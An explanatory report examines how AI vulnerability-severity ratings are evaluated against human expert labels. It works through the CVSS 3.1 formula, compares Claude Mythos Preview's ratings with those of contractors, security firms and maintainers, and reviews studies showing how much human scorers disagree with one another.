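# Agreement with human experts as a measure of AI security judgment

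## What does it mean to grade an AI's security judgments against experts?

Software vulnerabilities are flaws in programs that an attacker could use to do harm. Organisations often learn of more flaws than they can repair at once, so they rate each one for severity and begin with the worst. Language models now do some of this rating. A model reads source code or a written bug report and returns a verdict such as "High", or a number from 0 to 10. To test the verdict, an evaluator usually checks whether it matches a professional's rating of the same flaw. The makers of such systems often cite the percentage of matches over a few hundred flaws as evidence of competence.

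Feng, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Narratives Mislead*, ran such a test by giving eight language models 240 reports from Huntr, a platform where outside researchers report bugs to software vendors. The answer key was the rating that the vendor and the researcher had already agreed on for each report. They measured how often a model chose the right severity level, how far its score was off, and in which direction. For some reports, they also traced the error to the particular judgment behind it.

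The ratings in such an answer key are *reference labels*, which are human ratings that an evaluation treats as correct. These labels can be wrong. The vendor and the researcher on Huntr could both have misread a flaw, and the researcher had a reason to argue for a high rating, since rewards on such platforms typically grow with severity. The value of matching a label therefore depends on who wrote it and what that person knew.

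### Who rates vulnerabilities

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. Each publicly known vulnerability can receive a CVE, an identifier that lets everyone refer to the same flaw. CNAs are the organisations that assign these identifiers. Many are vendors covering their own products, while others are open-source maintainers, vulnerability researchers, national incident response teams or companies that run bug bounties. A CNA may also supply a severity score, so a published score may come from someone who wrote the code or someone who had never seen it before.

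Most scores follow the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which is owned by FIRST, a US-based non-profit that supports computer security response teams. According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 Specification Document*, the organisation that maintains the product usually produces the score, or a third party does so on its behalf. AI developers sometimes also hire outside security professionals to review a model's findings and rate them afresh.

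Researchers have often taken their reference labels from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs. NVD staff score vulnerabilities using the CVE's description, its references and other public information, without testing the vulnerabilities themselves. When that information is missing, unclear or contradictory, staff assume the worst case to avoid under-reporting, according to the NVD's *General FAQs*. An NVD score of 9.8 can therefore mean either that a flaw is extremely serious or that the public information was not enough to rule that out.

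The supply of NVD labels has also changed. NIST (2026) reported that CVE submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and that its staff could not keep up even after processing a record of nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that the year's disclosures had passed 100,000 by November. On April 15, 2026, NIST stopped routinely adding its own score when the CNA has already given one, and it postpones work on CVEs outside its priority criteria. An evaluator who draws labels from the database now gets a mixture of scorers, many of them vendors rating their own products.

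The National Vulnerability Database has also graded human scorers by agreement. It automatically compared each CVE Numbering Authority's data with its own and tied the authority's "acceptance level" to how well the two aligned.

### How CVSS turns judgments into a number

FIRST published version 3.1 of CVSS in 2019 and version 4.0 in 2023. NVD staff use both, but much of the research on human and machine scoring concerns version 3.1. The core of version 3.1 is the base score, which a scorer produces by choosing a value for each of eight base metrics. Each possible value has a fixed constant.

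| Metric | What the scorer decides | Values and constants |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector (AV) | How close the attacker must get | Network 0.85; Adjacent 0.62; Local 0.55; Physical 0.2 |
| Attack Complexity (AC) | Whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | Low 0.77; High 0.44 |
| Privileges Required (PR) | What access the attacker must already have | None 0.85; Low 0.62 (0.68 if Scope is Changed); High 0.27 (0.5 if Scope is Changed) |
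| User Interaction (UI) | Whether some other person must take part | None 0.85; Required 0.62 |
| Scope (S) | Whether the harm can reach parts of the system under a different security authority | Unchanged or Changed (selects the version of the formula) |
| Confidentiality (C) | How much protected information leaks | High 0.56; Low 0.22; None 0 |
| Integrity (I) | How much data the attacker can alter | High 0.56; Low 0.22; None 0 |
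| Availability (A) | How far the attacker can put the system out of action | High 0.56; Low 0.22; None 0 |

Several definitions leave room for judgment. Confidentiality is rated High when all information leaks, or when only some leaks but the loss has "a direct, serious impact". FIRST gives the example of a stolen administrator password. Scorers have to decide for themselves which impacts are serious. They must also limit the impact to a reasonable final outcome that they are confident an attacker could achieve, and they can disagree about that too.

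The eight values together form the vector, which scorers write in shorthand, for example AV:N/AC:L/PR:L/UI:N/S:U/C:L/I:L/A:N. From there the score follows in four steps, which NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* also set out:

1. Combine the three kinds of harm into an impact sub-score: ISS = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A).
2. Convert it to Impact. With Scope Unchanged, Impact = 6.42 × ISS. With Scope Changed, Impact = 7.52 × (ISS − 0.029) − 3.25 × (ISS − 0.02)¹⁵.
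3. Compute Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI.
4. If Impact is zero or less, the score is 0. Otherwise add Impact and Exploitability, multiply the sum by 1.08 if Scope is Changed, cap the result at 10, and round up to one decimal place.

The score then falls into one of five severity levels: None (0.0), Low (0.1 to 3.9), Medium (4.0 to 6.9), High (7.0 to 8.9) or Critical (9.0 to 10.0).

Calculating the score from the vector is arithmetic, which a calculator does without error but language models sometimes get wrong. Feng and colleagues found two models that wrote down a vector that scores 10.0 and then reported 9.8. An evaluator can remove such errors by recomputing the score from the model's own vector, leaving only the model's judgment on the eight metrics to grade.

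CVSS measures severity, not risk, as FIRST and NVD's *CVE FAQs* both state explicitly. The base score describes how bad a flaw is in a reasonable worst case, assuming that the attacker has already found it and that the software runs in the vulnerable configuration. CVSS does not account for how many customers use the product, how much money a breach would cost or whether lives are at stake. Optional Temporal metrics adjust the score for factors such as the existence of working attack code, and Environmental metrics adjust it for one organisation's own set-up, but most publishers give only the base score. A reviewer who lowers a flaw's score because few people run the affected software is judging risk, so a mismatch with a model that rated severity is not evidence against the model.

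### One flaw, four defensible scores

In one example of stored cross-site scripting, a common flaw in web applications, an attacker with an ordinary account posts a comment that contains a script. The site saves the comment without neutralising the script, which then runs in the browser of anyone who opens the page. Suppose scorers agree on six of the metrics: the attack comes over the network (AV:N), works reliably (AC:L), needs a basic account (PR:L), exposes some information (C:L), alters some data (I:L) and interrupts nothing (A:N).

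User Interaction and Scope are harder to score. For User Interaction, the victim has to open the page, which looks like an action by another person, but visitors to a website open pages anyway. For Scope, the flaw is in the web application but the script runs in the victim's browser, so a scorer has to decide whether the browser falls under a separate security authority. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 196 CVSS users and found inconsistent answers on both metrics.

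The impact sub-score is 1 − (0.78 × 0.78 × 1) = 0.3916 on every reading. Impact is then 6.42 × 0.3916, or about 2.51, with Scope Unchanged, and about 2.73 with Scope Changed, where the term raised to the fifteenth power is close to zero. Exploitability depends on both disputed metrics, since the constant for Privileges Required also varies with Scope. For the reading with Required and Unchanged, it is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.62, or about 2.07.

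| User Interaction | Scope | Impact | Exploitability | Score | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required | Unchanged | 2.51 | 2.07 | 4.6 | Medium |
| None | Unchanged | 2.51 | 2.84 | 5.4 | Medium |
| Required | Changed | 2.73 | 2.27 | 5.4 | Medium |
| None | Changed | 2.73 | 3.11 | 6.4 | Medium |

Suppose a model answers Required for User Interaction and Changed for Scope, while the reviewer answers None and Unchanged. If their other six answers match, both can still arrive at a score of 5.4. An evaluator who compares scores or severity levels will then record full agreement, while one who compares vectors will record agreement on six of the eight metrics. Such coincidences are unavoidable because the system has 2,592 possible vectors but only 101 possible scores.

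Near a boundary between levels, the opposite happens. Suppose anyone can reliably exploit a flaw over the network, without an account or a user's help, and gain total control of the affected component but nothing beyond it. Scope is Unchanged, and the other seven metrics have their most severe values. Impact is about 5.87 and Exploitability about 3.89, so the score is 9.8, which is Critical. If the attacker needs a basic account, Privileges Required becomes Low, which lowers one constant from 0.85 to 0.62. Exploitability falls to about 2.84 and the score to 8.8, which is High. Changing only User Interaction to Required, or only Attack Vector to Adjacent, also replaces 0.85 with 0.62 and gives 8.8.

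A one-point gap from a single metric is thus enough to count the model as disagreeing here. In the cross-site scripting case, two scorers who both answer None for User Interaction and differ only on Scope are also one point apart, at 5.4 and 6.4, but the evaluator counts them as agreeing because both scores are Medium. An overall figure for agreement on severity levels includes both kinds of case, so without the vectors a reader cannot tell how often the model and the experts assessed the flaw the same way.

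### Agreeing and being right

*Reliability* is how closely repeated or independent ratings of the same item agree. *Validity* is how well a rating measures what it is meant to measure, which for CVSS is the flaw's actual severity. An agreement rate is direct evidence only about reliability.

Suppose a bug report describes a flaw in a website's upload page but doesn't mention that only logged-in users can reach the page. Two reviewers, working separately from the report, both set Privileges Required to None and arrive at a score of 9.8, Critical. The correct value is Low, which gives a score of 8.8, High. The reviewers agree perfectly, but both are wrong because the report left out the login requirement. A model graded against their score will be marked correct if it reads only the report and answers 9.8, and wrong if it reads the source code, finds the login check and answers 8.8.

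Shared error can come from scoring rules as well as from careless report writers. The NVD's rule of assuming the worst where information is missing is a *rater convention*, a scoring habit that raters share whether or not it reflects the harm a flaw can do. The rule makes scorers more consistent with each other, but it also makes them all overrate a flaw's severity when the missing detail would have shown it to be mild.

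If two people give different values to the same metric of the same flaw, at most one of them can be right. Poor reliability therefore limits how valid the judgments can be, but good reliability does not guarantee validity, because people can agree on a wrong value.

### Why evaluators fall back on experts

It would be better to compare a model's ratings with severity itself, but severity can't be measured directly. A tester can sometimes settle a single metric by trying the attack, for instance to see whether it works without an account, and some other checks don't rely on opinion either. However, people still have to judge how much worse a total data leak is than a partial one, and how much the need to trick a user should lower the severity.

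The CVSS formula is itself a record of such decisions. *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022) describes how it was developed. Members of the FIRST committee in charge of CVSS wrote vectors for a set of real vulnerabilities and used their own judgment to label each vector Low, MedLow, MedHigh, High or Critical. Hired mathematicians then looked for an equation that would give every vector a score in the range for its label. They could not find one, so FIRST accepted errors of up to half a point. The specification does not explain the choice of constants or the fifteenth power.

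NIST also used experts to test whether the equation was valid. Mell and colleagues chose the 66 vectors that cover 90% of the vulnerabilities published in the NVD and showed them in pairs to twelve members of the same committee, who judged which of each pair was more severe and whether the difference was large. A voting procedure merged the twelve orderings into one. The official scores were on average 0.13 points, and at most 0.40 points, from the nearest set of scores fully consistent with the merged ordering.

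That close fit is good evidence that the equation does what its designers wanted. It is weaker evidence about real-world severity, because the twelve judges belonged to the committee that maintains the equation and nobody compared their orderings with the damage from real attacks. The judges also worked from finished vectors, so the study does not show whether people choose the right vector for a real flaw.

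An expert's CVSS score therefore reflects both the committee's opinion about how much each metric should count and the expert's own judgment in making the eight choices. Everyone who uses the formula applies the same weights, so if a model and a reviewer both do the arithmetic correctly, any difference between their scores comes from the eight choices.

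## What happened when different experts checked one company's AI severity ratings?

Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude language models, announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. The new model was far better than earlier Claude models at finding vulnerabilities and writing working attacks. Anthropic at first gave it only to selected partners, so that they could fix important software before similar models spread. The model also rated the severity of the vulnerabilities it found. Over the next seven months, contractors, security firms and software maintainers rated many of the same vulnerabilities, and their agreement with the model ranged from about 50% to nearly 90%.

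### The contractors' 89%

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the ratings came about. Anthropic's researchers placed an open-source program and its source code in a container with no internet access and asked the model to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, ran the program to test suspected flaws and wrote a bug report. Another copy of the model then judged whether the bug was real and interesting, to filter out flaws that would affect almost nobody. Anthropic had professional contractors check the most severe bugs before it told the maintainers about them.

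The contractors had reviewed 198 reports by then. They gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them and were within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues said they could not be certain how severe the unreviewed findings were, but that if the results held, Anthropic would have found over a thousand more Critical vulnerabilities and thousands more High ones.

The 198 reviewed reports were probably not representative of the thousands to which the result was extended, since Anthropic put the highest-severity bugs at the front of the queue. Raters who give most flaws the same severity level also often match by chance, and any contractor who saw the model's rating first may have leaned towards it. "Within one level" is a generous standard. If a reviewer lowers a High to a Medium, the two ratings are still within one level, but the flaw drops out of the High and Critical totals that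 Anthropic was announcing.

### A larger sample in May

Anthropic's May 22 update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), covers a much larger sample. By then, the model had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and produced 23,019 findings, of which it rated 6,202 High or Critical. Reviewers had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202. Nearly all the reviewers came from six outside security firms, and they reproduced each issue and reassessed its severity.

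The experts judged 1,587 findings (90.6%) to be real flaws and rated 1,094 of those (62.4% of all findings checked) High or Critical. They rated the other 493 real flaws below the model's ratings. So 69% of the real flaws kept a High or Critical rating.

A flaw that dropped to Medium no longer matches the model's rating, so exact agreement on these real flaws was at most 69%, compared with 89% in April. The lower figure doesn't necessarily mean the model got worse in six weeks. The April sample may have included more clear-cut cases, or more findings that the model had rated Medium or Low.

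The bugs that Anthropic (2026) counts as "real" on its public dashboard include bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, for example because they fall outside the project's threat model (the attacks that the project sets out to resist). A maintainer might not consider some of these bugs to be vulnerabilities.

Anthropic then applied the 62.4% rate to all 6,202 findings and projected nearly 3,900 High or Critical vulnerabilities. This projection is more careful than the April one because it allows for both false findings and inflated ratings. It still assumes that the 4,450 unreviewed findings would be confirmed as High or Critical at the same rate as those reviewed first.

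### Echo's 27 public cases

Echo, a company that sells software supply chain security, compared the model's severity ratings with those published after the flaws became public. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports the results for 27 CVEs. The published ratings came from the affected maintainers and from independent CVSS scoring, so not all of them reflect the maintainers' view.

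| Level | Model's ratings | Later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 8 | 1 |
| High | 15 | 16 |
| Medium | 4 | 8 |
| Low | 0 | 2 |

The experts' severity ratings matched the model's for 13 of the 27 flaws, or 48%. The model overstated the severity of 13 others and understated one, a flaw in the command-line tool jq. The experts agreed with only one of its eight Critical ratings. With so few flaws, each one changes the agreement rate by almost four percentage points. These were also the flaws that happened to become public early, not a random sample of the model's output.

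Two of the downgrades are worth following in detail, because the records show what the raters disagreed about.

### Temporal: Critical or 2.3?

Temporal makes server software that runs long, multi-step jobs called workflows. Teams or customers can share a cluster of servers, and separate "namespaces" keep their workflows apart. The model found that a user in one namespace could interfere with workflows in another. Anthropic's public page for the finding, *ANT-2026-DJBBBBPE · temporalio/temporal* (2026), listed the model's rating as Critical and had no rating from a security firm. The model found the flaw by analysing the code, and according to the page, nobody had yet reproduced it by running the software.

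Temporal rated the flaw 2.3, Low, under CVSS version 4.0. According to Temporal's *Cross Namespace Access via Batch Operation* (2026), the attacker needs a "writer" account in some namespace on the same cluster and must know or guess the identifiers of the victim's workflows. The server must also give its internal components authority across namespaces. Under these conditions, the attacker can signal, reset or delete the victim's workflows. Help Net Security described the attacker's namespace as one that already holds a privileged internal credential, which makes the attack sound harder than it is. Temporal says the credential belongs to a server component that the attacker misdirects, and the attacker needs only an ordinary account.

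The CVSS 3.1 formula helps show where the ratings differ. Temporal's judgments translate roughly into a network attack with high complexity, low privileges, no user interaction, changed scope, and low harm to integrity and availability. Those values give 4.9, which is Medium, so part of the gap between Critical and Low comes from the version of CVSS that Temporal used. Another scorer might set Attack Complexity to Low because an attacker could easily learn the identifiers, and set Integrity and Availability to High because deleting another customer's workflows is serious. The score would then be 9.6, which is Critical.

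Temporal knows better than any outsider how guessable its identifiers are, but its knowledge of the code does not settle how serious it is to delete someone else's workflows. A customer who lost them might agree with the model's rating. The server configuration was not unusual either, since Temporal acknowledged that the flaw also affected its own hosted service under the same preconditions. In its own assessment, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency called the technical impact "partial", which gives some support to a rating below Critical but not specifically to Low.

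### MinIO: three raters, three levels

MinIO is a system for storing large amounts of data across many machines. The model rated a flaw in MinIO Critical, an outside security firm rated the flaw High, and the maintainers settled on Medium. GitLab's *CVE-2026-42600* (2026) explains that the flaw lets an attacker read files outside the storage area on multi-machine installations. The attacker needs a token signed with the cluster's root password.

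Here the downgrade is easier to defend. Someone with the root password already controls the stored data, so the flaw adds only the ability to read other files on the host. That can still matter, because the attacker can read any file the MinIO process can, and an installation that runs with full administrator rights exposes much more than a restricted one. The source code does not show which set-up is typical.

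Intruder, a security company that republishes CVE data, lists the flaw at 6.9 under CVSS version 4.0 and 4.9 under version 3.1, both Medium. Under version 3.1, a flaw that only lets an attacker read data can score at most 8.6, which is below Critical. The model's Critical rating therefore cannot be a version 3.1 score for the flaw as the advisory describes it. The model may have counted what an attacker could do next with the files, such as using passwords found in them, or it may not have been applying CVSS at all.

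Anthropic does not publish CVSS vectors for the model's ratings, so outsiders cannot see how the model weighed each factor. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines severity as the assessor's rating of impact, on four levels. CVSS also counts how hard the attack is. If the model rated mainly the damage a successful attack would do, while MinIO's maintainers also gave weight to the root password, they could agree on every fact and still choose different levels. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-BRQZSDGZ · minio/minio* (2026) records that the company withdrew the MinIO finding on August 19 but does not include a reason.

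### VulnCheck's count of the ledger

Anthropic also keeps a public ledger of the findings it has reported or plans to report. Each entry begins as a cryptographic fingerprint of the finding, so anyone can later confirm that Anthropic did not rewrite the details. Once Anthropic or a security firm sends the report, the entry also shows any ratings from the model, the firm and the maintainer.

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data for prioritising vulnerabilities, went through the ledger about five months after the April announcement. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) covers the findings that both the model and the maintainer had rated. The model rated 91.5% of them High or Critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Garrity does not say how many findings there were.

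These two percentages are totals for each rater, so they limit how often the raters could have agreed on individual flaws but don't show how often they did. Because the totals differ by 40.2 points, the maintainers must have moved at least 40.2% of all the flaws from High or Critical to a lower rating. The model and the maintainers can therefore have agreed on whether a flaw was at least High in at most 59.8% of cases, and they cannot have chosen exactly the same rating more often than that.

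Garrity suspected that the model was making a generic judgment, and thought a prompt written by an expert in severity scoring could do much better. He also doubted Anthropic's figures for how many findings were real. He pointed to curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, whose lead developer Daniel Stenberg had looked into five findings from the model. Three were false, one was an ordinary bug and one was a vulnerability.

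### The November figures

By November 2, reviewers at the security firms had examined 6,376 findings and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic's dashboard now has a grid that compares Claude's first rating with the firm's rating for 1,868 findings. The grid combines Mythos Preview with other Claude models.

| Claude's rating | Firm: Critical | Firm: High | Firm: Medium | Firm: Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 |
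| High | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 |
| Medium | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 |
| Low | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 |

The ratings matched exactly in 88.0% of cases and were within one level in 97.9%, almost the same as in April. Nearly two thirds of the exact matches were flaws that both Claude and the firms rated High. The firms upheld 96% of Claude's High ratings but only 56% of its Critical ratings (170 of 302). Where the ratings differed, Claude's was higher in 169 cases and lower in 56.

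Claude's Critical ratings are useful to a team deciding what to repair first, but they are inflated. Claude gave that rating to 170 of the 189 flaws that the firms called Critical, so a team that started with Claude's Critical list would reach 90% of them early. The team would also give top priority to 132 flaws that the firms rated less severe, including 14 they rated Low. Three of the firms' Critical flaws would be at the very bottom of the queue.

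Of the 1,430 findings in the November grid that Claude rated High or Critical, the firms kept 1,373 at one of those levels, or 96%, compared with 69% of the real flaws in May. Much of this increase comes from which findings the grid includes. By May, the reviewers had already lowered 493 real flaws from High or Critical to Medium or Low, but the grid contains only 57 such cases, even though the firms had reviewed thousands more findings since then. Unless the firms later raised hundreds of those ratings again, most of the flaws they had downgraded by May are missing from the grid.

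Anthropic's order of reporting is the likely reason. The grid includes only findings on the ledger, and its 1,868 cases almost equal the 1,862 findings sent to maintainers after a firm's review. Anthropic says it prioritizes reporting Critical and High findings. When a firm lowers a rating to Medium, the finding is therefore less likely to enter the sample soon, which removes disagreements and raises the agreement rate. About 4,100 confirmed findings are outside the grid. The 88% agreement rate is accurate for the flaws Anthropic chose to report, but it cannot represent the model's ratings as a whole.

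### Why the percentages do not form a trend

Each headline figure measures something different, so their fall and later rise over time doesn't show that the model's judgment collapsed and then recovered.

| Comparison | Findings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors, April | 198 reviewed reports, most severe first | 89% exact agreement |
| Reviewers, May | 1,587 real flaws that the model rated High or Critical | 69% stayed High or Critical |
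| Maintainers and independent scorers (Echo) | 27 public CVEs | 48% exact agreement |
| Maintainers (VulnCheck) | Ledger findings with both ratings, number unknown | At most 60% on the same side of the line between High and Medium |
| Firms, November | 1,868 findings on the ledger | 88% exact agreement |

The agreement rate in the May review is 62% if false findings count as disagreements and 69% if they are excluded. Both figures leave out flaws that the model rated Medium or Low, so they cannot show whether it rated serious flaws too low.

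Selection also affects the comparisons with maintainers. A maintainer's rating usually enters the ledger through a published security advisory. Anthropic and the firms had reported 5,087 findings by November, but maintainers and other authorities had issued only 733 advisories and CVE records, and some findings have both. Maintainers who think a flaw is trivial can fix it without publishing an advisory, so their low opinion of its severity is never counted, which would make the model look better than it should. However, Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports straight to maintainers without a firm's review, so the maintainers' sample can include weaker findings that a firm would have filtered out.

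The raters also had different information. Claude gave its rating before any maintainer had commented, and Anthropic says Claude often had no access to a project's own severity rules. The firms took such rules into account. Maintainers also know how people install and use the software.

### Concessions and motives

Anthropic concedes that the firms tend to rate flaws lower than Claude does, which it attributes to their knowledge of each project. It adds that one maintainer may call a flaw critical where another would call it low. Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (June 2026) reads an earlier update as an admission that Claude had overestimated severity. Anthropic still publishes no grid for maintainers like the one for firms.

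Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the company generally defers to the maintainer when they disagree about severity, with exceptions such as when there is credible evidence that attackers are already using the flaw. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* instead allows OpenAI to go ahead with disclosure when views on severity differ materially. Anthropic's rule determines whose rating governs the process, but doesn't establish that the maintainer was right. By November the dashboard listed the Temporal flaw as Low. An evaluator who takes reference labels from such a listing would mark the model wrong on a case that is still open to argument.

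The rating will soon affect how long maintainers have before a flaw is made public. For flaws it reports from January 1, 2027, Anthropic aims to publish details after 30 days if they are Critical or High and after 45 days otherwise, or sooner if a patch appears. A maintainer who gets a rating lowered from High to Medium will gain up to 15 days. This incentive cannot explain the ratings from 2026, when the standard deadline was 90 days, but it will complicate any later comparison.

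Maintainers already had other reasons to prefer low ratings. A Critical flaw is embarrassing and demands immediate work, and several maintainers had told Anthropic that they were badly short of time. Some, like Temporal, also sell services built on the software. But a high rating helps a maintainer persuade users to install an update. Anthropic benefits when its model appears to have found thousands of severe flaws, though it also published the May figures that weakened that claim. The security firms may be reluctant to contradict the model because Anthropic brought them in, but they also write the reports that maintainers read and would lose credibility by exaggerating.

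Echo and VulnCheck have commercial interests too, since both gain if buyers distrust a model's own ratings. Ynetnews' *AI finds vulnerabilities faster* reports that Echo used its comparison to argue that judgment rather than detection is now the bottleneck in security. VulnCheck sells information that helps customers decide which flaws to fix. But both companies' counts rest largely on public records, so others can check them.

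In the MinIO case, the rating fell from Critical to High to Medium as the raters got closer to the project, ending with its maintainers. This fits Anthropic's explanation, because each rater probably knew more about the software than the one before. But the maintainers also have the most reason to prefer a low rating, so we can't tell from the pattern alone whether the rating fell because of better knowledge or self-interest. A fairer test would be to give the model the project's severity rules and a description of typical installations, then measure how much its ratings still differed from the human ones.

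## How often do human experts agree with each other about severity?

If a model matches reviewers on 88% of flaws, we need to know how often two reviewers would match each other to judge whether that is impressive. In the studies so far, people who score vulnerabilities independently choose the same severity level roughly 40% to 60% of the time. They agree about 80% of the time on narrower questions, such as the value of one metric or which of two vectors is worse.

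### A survey of 196 scorers

In the winter of 2020–21, Wunder and colleagues asked 196 people who use CVSS at work to score real vulnerabilities under version 3.1. Participants averaged about six years of experience with CVSS, and half called themselves advanced or expert. The researchers chose eight vulnerabilities, partly to test judgments that 21 experienced scorers had earlier said cause arguments. Working from short written descriptions, 97 participants scored four of the vulnerabilities and the other 99 scored the remaining four.

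In two of the flaws, a victim opens a PDF containing a malicious image, which lets the attacker run code. FIRST's guidance sets Attack Vector to Local for the flaw in Adobe Acrobat, which opens the document on the victim's computer, and to Network for the one in the Chrome browser. Of 99 participants, 59 chose Local for Acrobat and 70 chose Network for Chrome. A third flaw was in an Android banking app that fails to check a server's identity. For this flaw, 66 participants chose the recommended value, Network, and 29 chose Adjacent. One participant argued that the attacker would most likely be on the same local network as the victim.

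Participants rated User Interaction for two cross-site scripting flaws. In the reflected kind, the victim has to click the attacker's link, and about three quarters of participants chose Required. In the stored kind, the victim only has to open a page, and 57 of 97 participants chose Required, which the paper reports as 58%. According to FIRST's published examples, the answer for the stored kind is Required, because visiting the page counts as interaction.

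Participants split about 60 to 40 over Scope on all five flaws for which the researchers examined it. Between 59 and 63 participants chose Unchanged each time, which contradicts FIRST's guidance for the two cross-site scripting flaws and matches it for the other three. The split was nearly the same whichever answer was correct, so many participants were probably following a personal habit. They still paid some attention to the flaw, though, since only 14 of 97 chose Changed for a server that merely reveals its version number.

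Wunder and colleagues also released the raw counts in *CVSS – Main Survey – Results* (2023). The last column below is the share of all pairs of participants in which both chose the same severity level, calculated from those counts.

| Flaw | Published score | None | Low | Medium | High | Critical | Pairs that agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflected cross-site scripting | 6.1 Medium | 3 | 3 | 49 | 31 | 11 | 37% |
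| Stored cross-site scripting | 5.4 Medium | 1 | 3 | 44 | 37 | 12 | 36% |
| Database injection (Cisco) | 7.2 High | 0 | 0 | 25 | 52 | 20 | 39% |
| Server reveals its version (Cisco) | 5.3 Medium | 9 | 6 | 68 | 11 | 3 | 51% |
| Malicious PDF in Acrobat | 7.8 High | 0 | 2 | 25 | 65 | 7 | 50% |
| Malicious PDF in Chrome | 8.8 High | 3 | 2 | 21 | 64 | 9 | 47% |
| Banking app skips identity check | 7.4 High | 0 | 4 | 44 | 41 | 10 | 37% |
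| Login cookie lacks a protective setting | 6.1 Medium | 7 | 18 | 46 | 26 | 2 | 32% |

On average, two participants agreed 41% of the time. Participants' ratings matched the level published by the NVD or in FIRST's examples in 429 of 784 cases (55%). For the banking app, more participants chose Medium than High, the published level.

Differences over User Interaction and Scope cannot explain all of this disagreement. The stored cross-site scripting flaw has the same published vector as one reading of the earlier worked example, where every combination of those two metrics gave a Medium rating. Yet 49 of the 97 participants rated the flaw High or Critical, probably mainly because they disagreed about the harm. For loss of confidentiality, 46 chose High, 42 chose Low and 9 chose None. Setting both Confidentiality and Integrity to High raises the published score from 5.4 to 8.7.

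The survey may make scorers look less consistent than they are at work. The researchers chose flaws that they expected to give scorers trouble, and most participants in the first group did not know what the cross-site scripting software was for. At work, scorers usually know more about the flaw, and 107 of the 196 said that colleagues always or often review their scores.

### The same people nine months later

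In autumn 2021, 59 of the participants rescored two flaws they had rated before, mixed in with two that were new to them. Forty of the 59 (68%) gave at least one of the repeated flaws a different severity level. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 changed, 27 upwards and 24 downwards.

Participants matched their own ratings from nine months earlier 57% of the time, so they would have scored 57% on a test that used those ratings as the answer key. On the same four flaws, two different people in the main survey matched about 42% of the time. People disagreed with their earlier selves about three quarters as often as with someone else, so settled differences of opinion can explain only a small part of the disagreement. Self-agreement might be higher for ordinary flaws, because two of the four had caused more disagreement than similar flaws and the other two arguably are not vulnerabilities.

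Wunder and colleagues also looked for traits that predicted better scoring, defined as matching FIRST's guidance on the metrics under study. Years of experience with CVSS, FIRST's training courses and self-rated knowledge of the documentation made no difference. People who said they consulted the documentation while scoring did about 0.4 of a standard deviation better. The strongest predictor was how many of seven questions about the documentation a participant answered correctly. All the traits together explained only about 12% of the variation. Since the documentation contains the guidance that defined a correct answer, the findings about documentation use and knowledge mainly show that people who look up the rules follow them more closely.

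### Studies that found more agreement

Wunder and colleagues describe two earlier experiments that compared scorers with the NVD. In one, *An expert-based investigation of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (Holm and Afridi, 2015), 384 people each scored ten NVD vulnerabilities under CVSS version 2. Three of the vulnerabilities were the same for everyone, and seven were chosen at random. The severity level matched the NVD's in 62% of the ratings. Random flaws are probably easier to agree on than flaws picked for being contentious, and the NVD used only three severity levels for version 2.

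Allodi and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the accuracy of software vulnerability assessments*, had 73 students and professionals score 30 vulnerabilities under CVSS version 3.0. Computer science students matched the NVD's metric values less often than security students and security professionals did, but even those two groups gave a broad range of scores. The researchers left out the Scope metric, a likely source of disagreement, because the designers of CVSS disagreed about it. Unlike Wunder and colleagues, they found that accuracy rose with experience. The results may differ because Allodi's participants included students and so varied more in skill than a group of working scorers.

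The NIST test of the CVSS formula is the strongest evidence for the view that experts usually agree. Mell and colleagues asked the twelve committee members which of two vectors was worse, or whether the two were equal. On average, any two members disagreed on 22.5% of the pairs of vectors, including 14.4% that they ranked in opposite orders. Mell and colleagues describe this as "general agreement", which is fair for a task with three possible answers.

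However, these experts worked from finished vectors, so they did not have to make the judgments that the survey's participants disagreed on. They also took 3.5 hours on average, while the median scorer in the 2020–21 survey spends five minutes on a vulnerability.

### The NVD's agreement test

The NVD assigns acceptance levels to CNAs through a programme called CVMAP. According to NVD's *How We Assess Acceptance Levels*, each assessment covers the metric values of a CNA's latest 40 scored CVEs, which makes 320 comparisons under CVSS 3.1. A CNA that matches on fewer than 70% is rated "Reference", one that reaches 70% is rated "Contributor", and one that reaches 95% is rated "Provider". NVD's *Understanding Acceptance Levels* explains that the NVD treats a Provider's scores as equal to its own and may check as few as one in ten.

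The programme treats agreement with NVD analysts as competence. The analysts use only public information, so a vendor that scores a flaw correctly from private knowledge of its product can still lose marks. It would be a benefit of the programme if this led vendors to publish what they know, but they can also avoid losing marks by just copying the analysts' habits. Companies also advertise their results as a sign of quality. WhiteSource, a software security company, announced its top level as an "Elite Provider Ranking".

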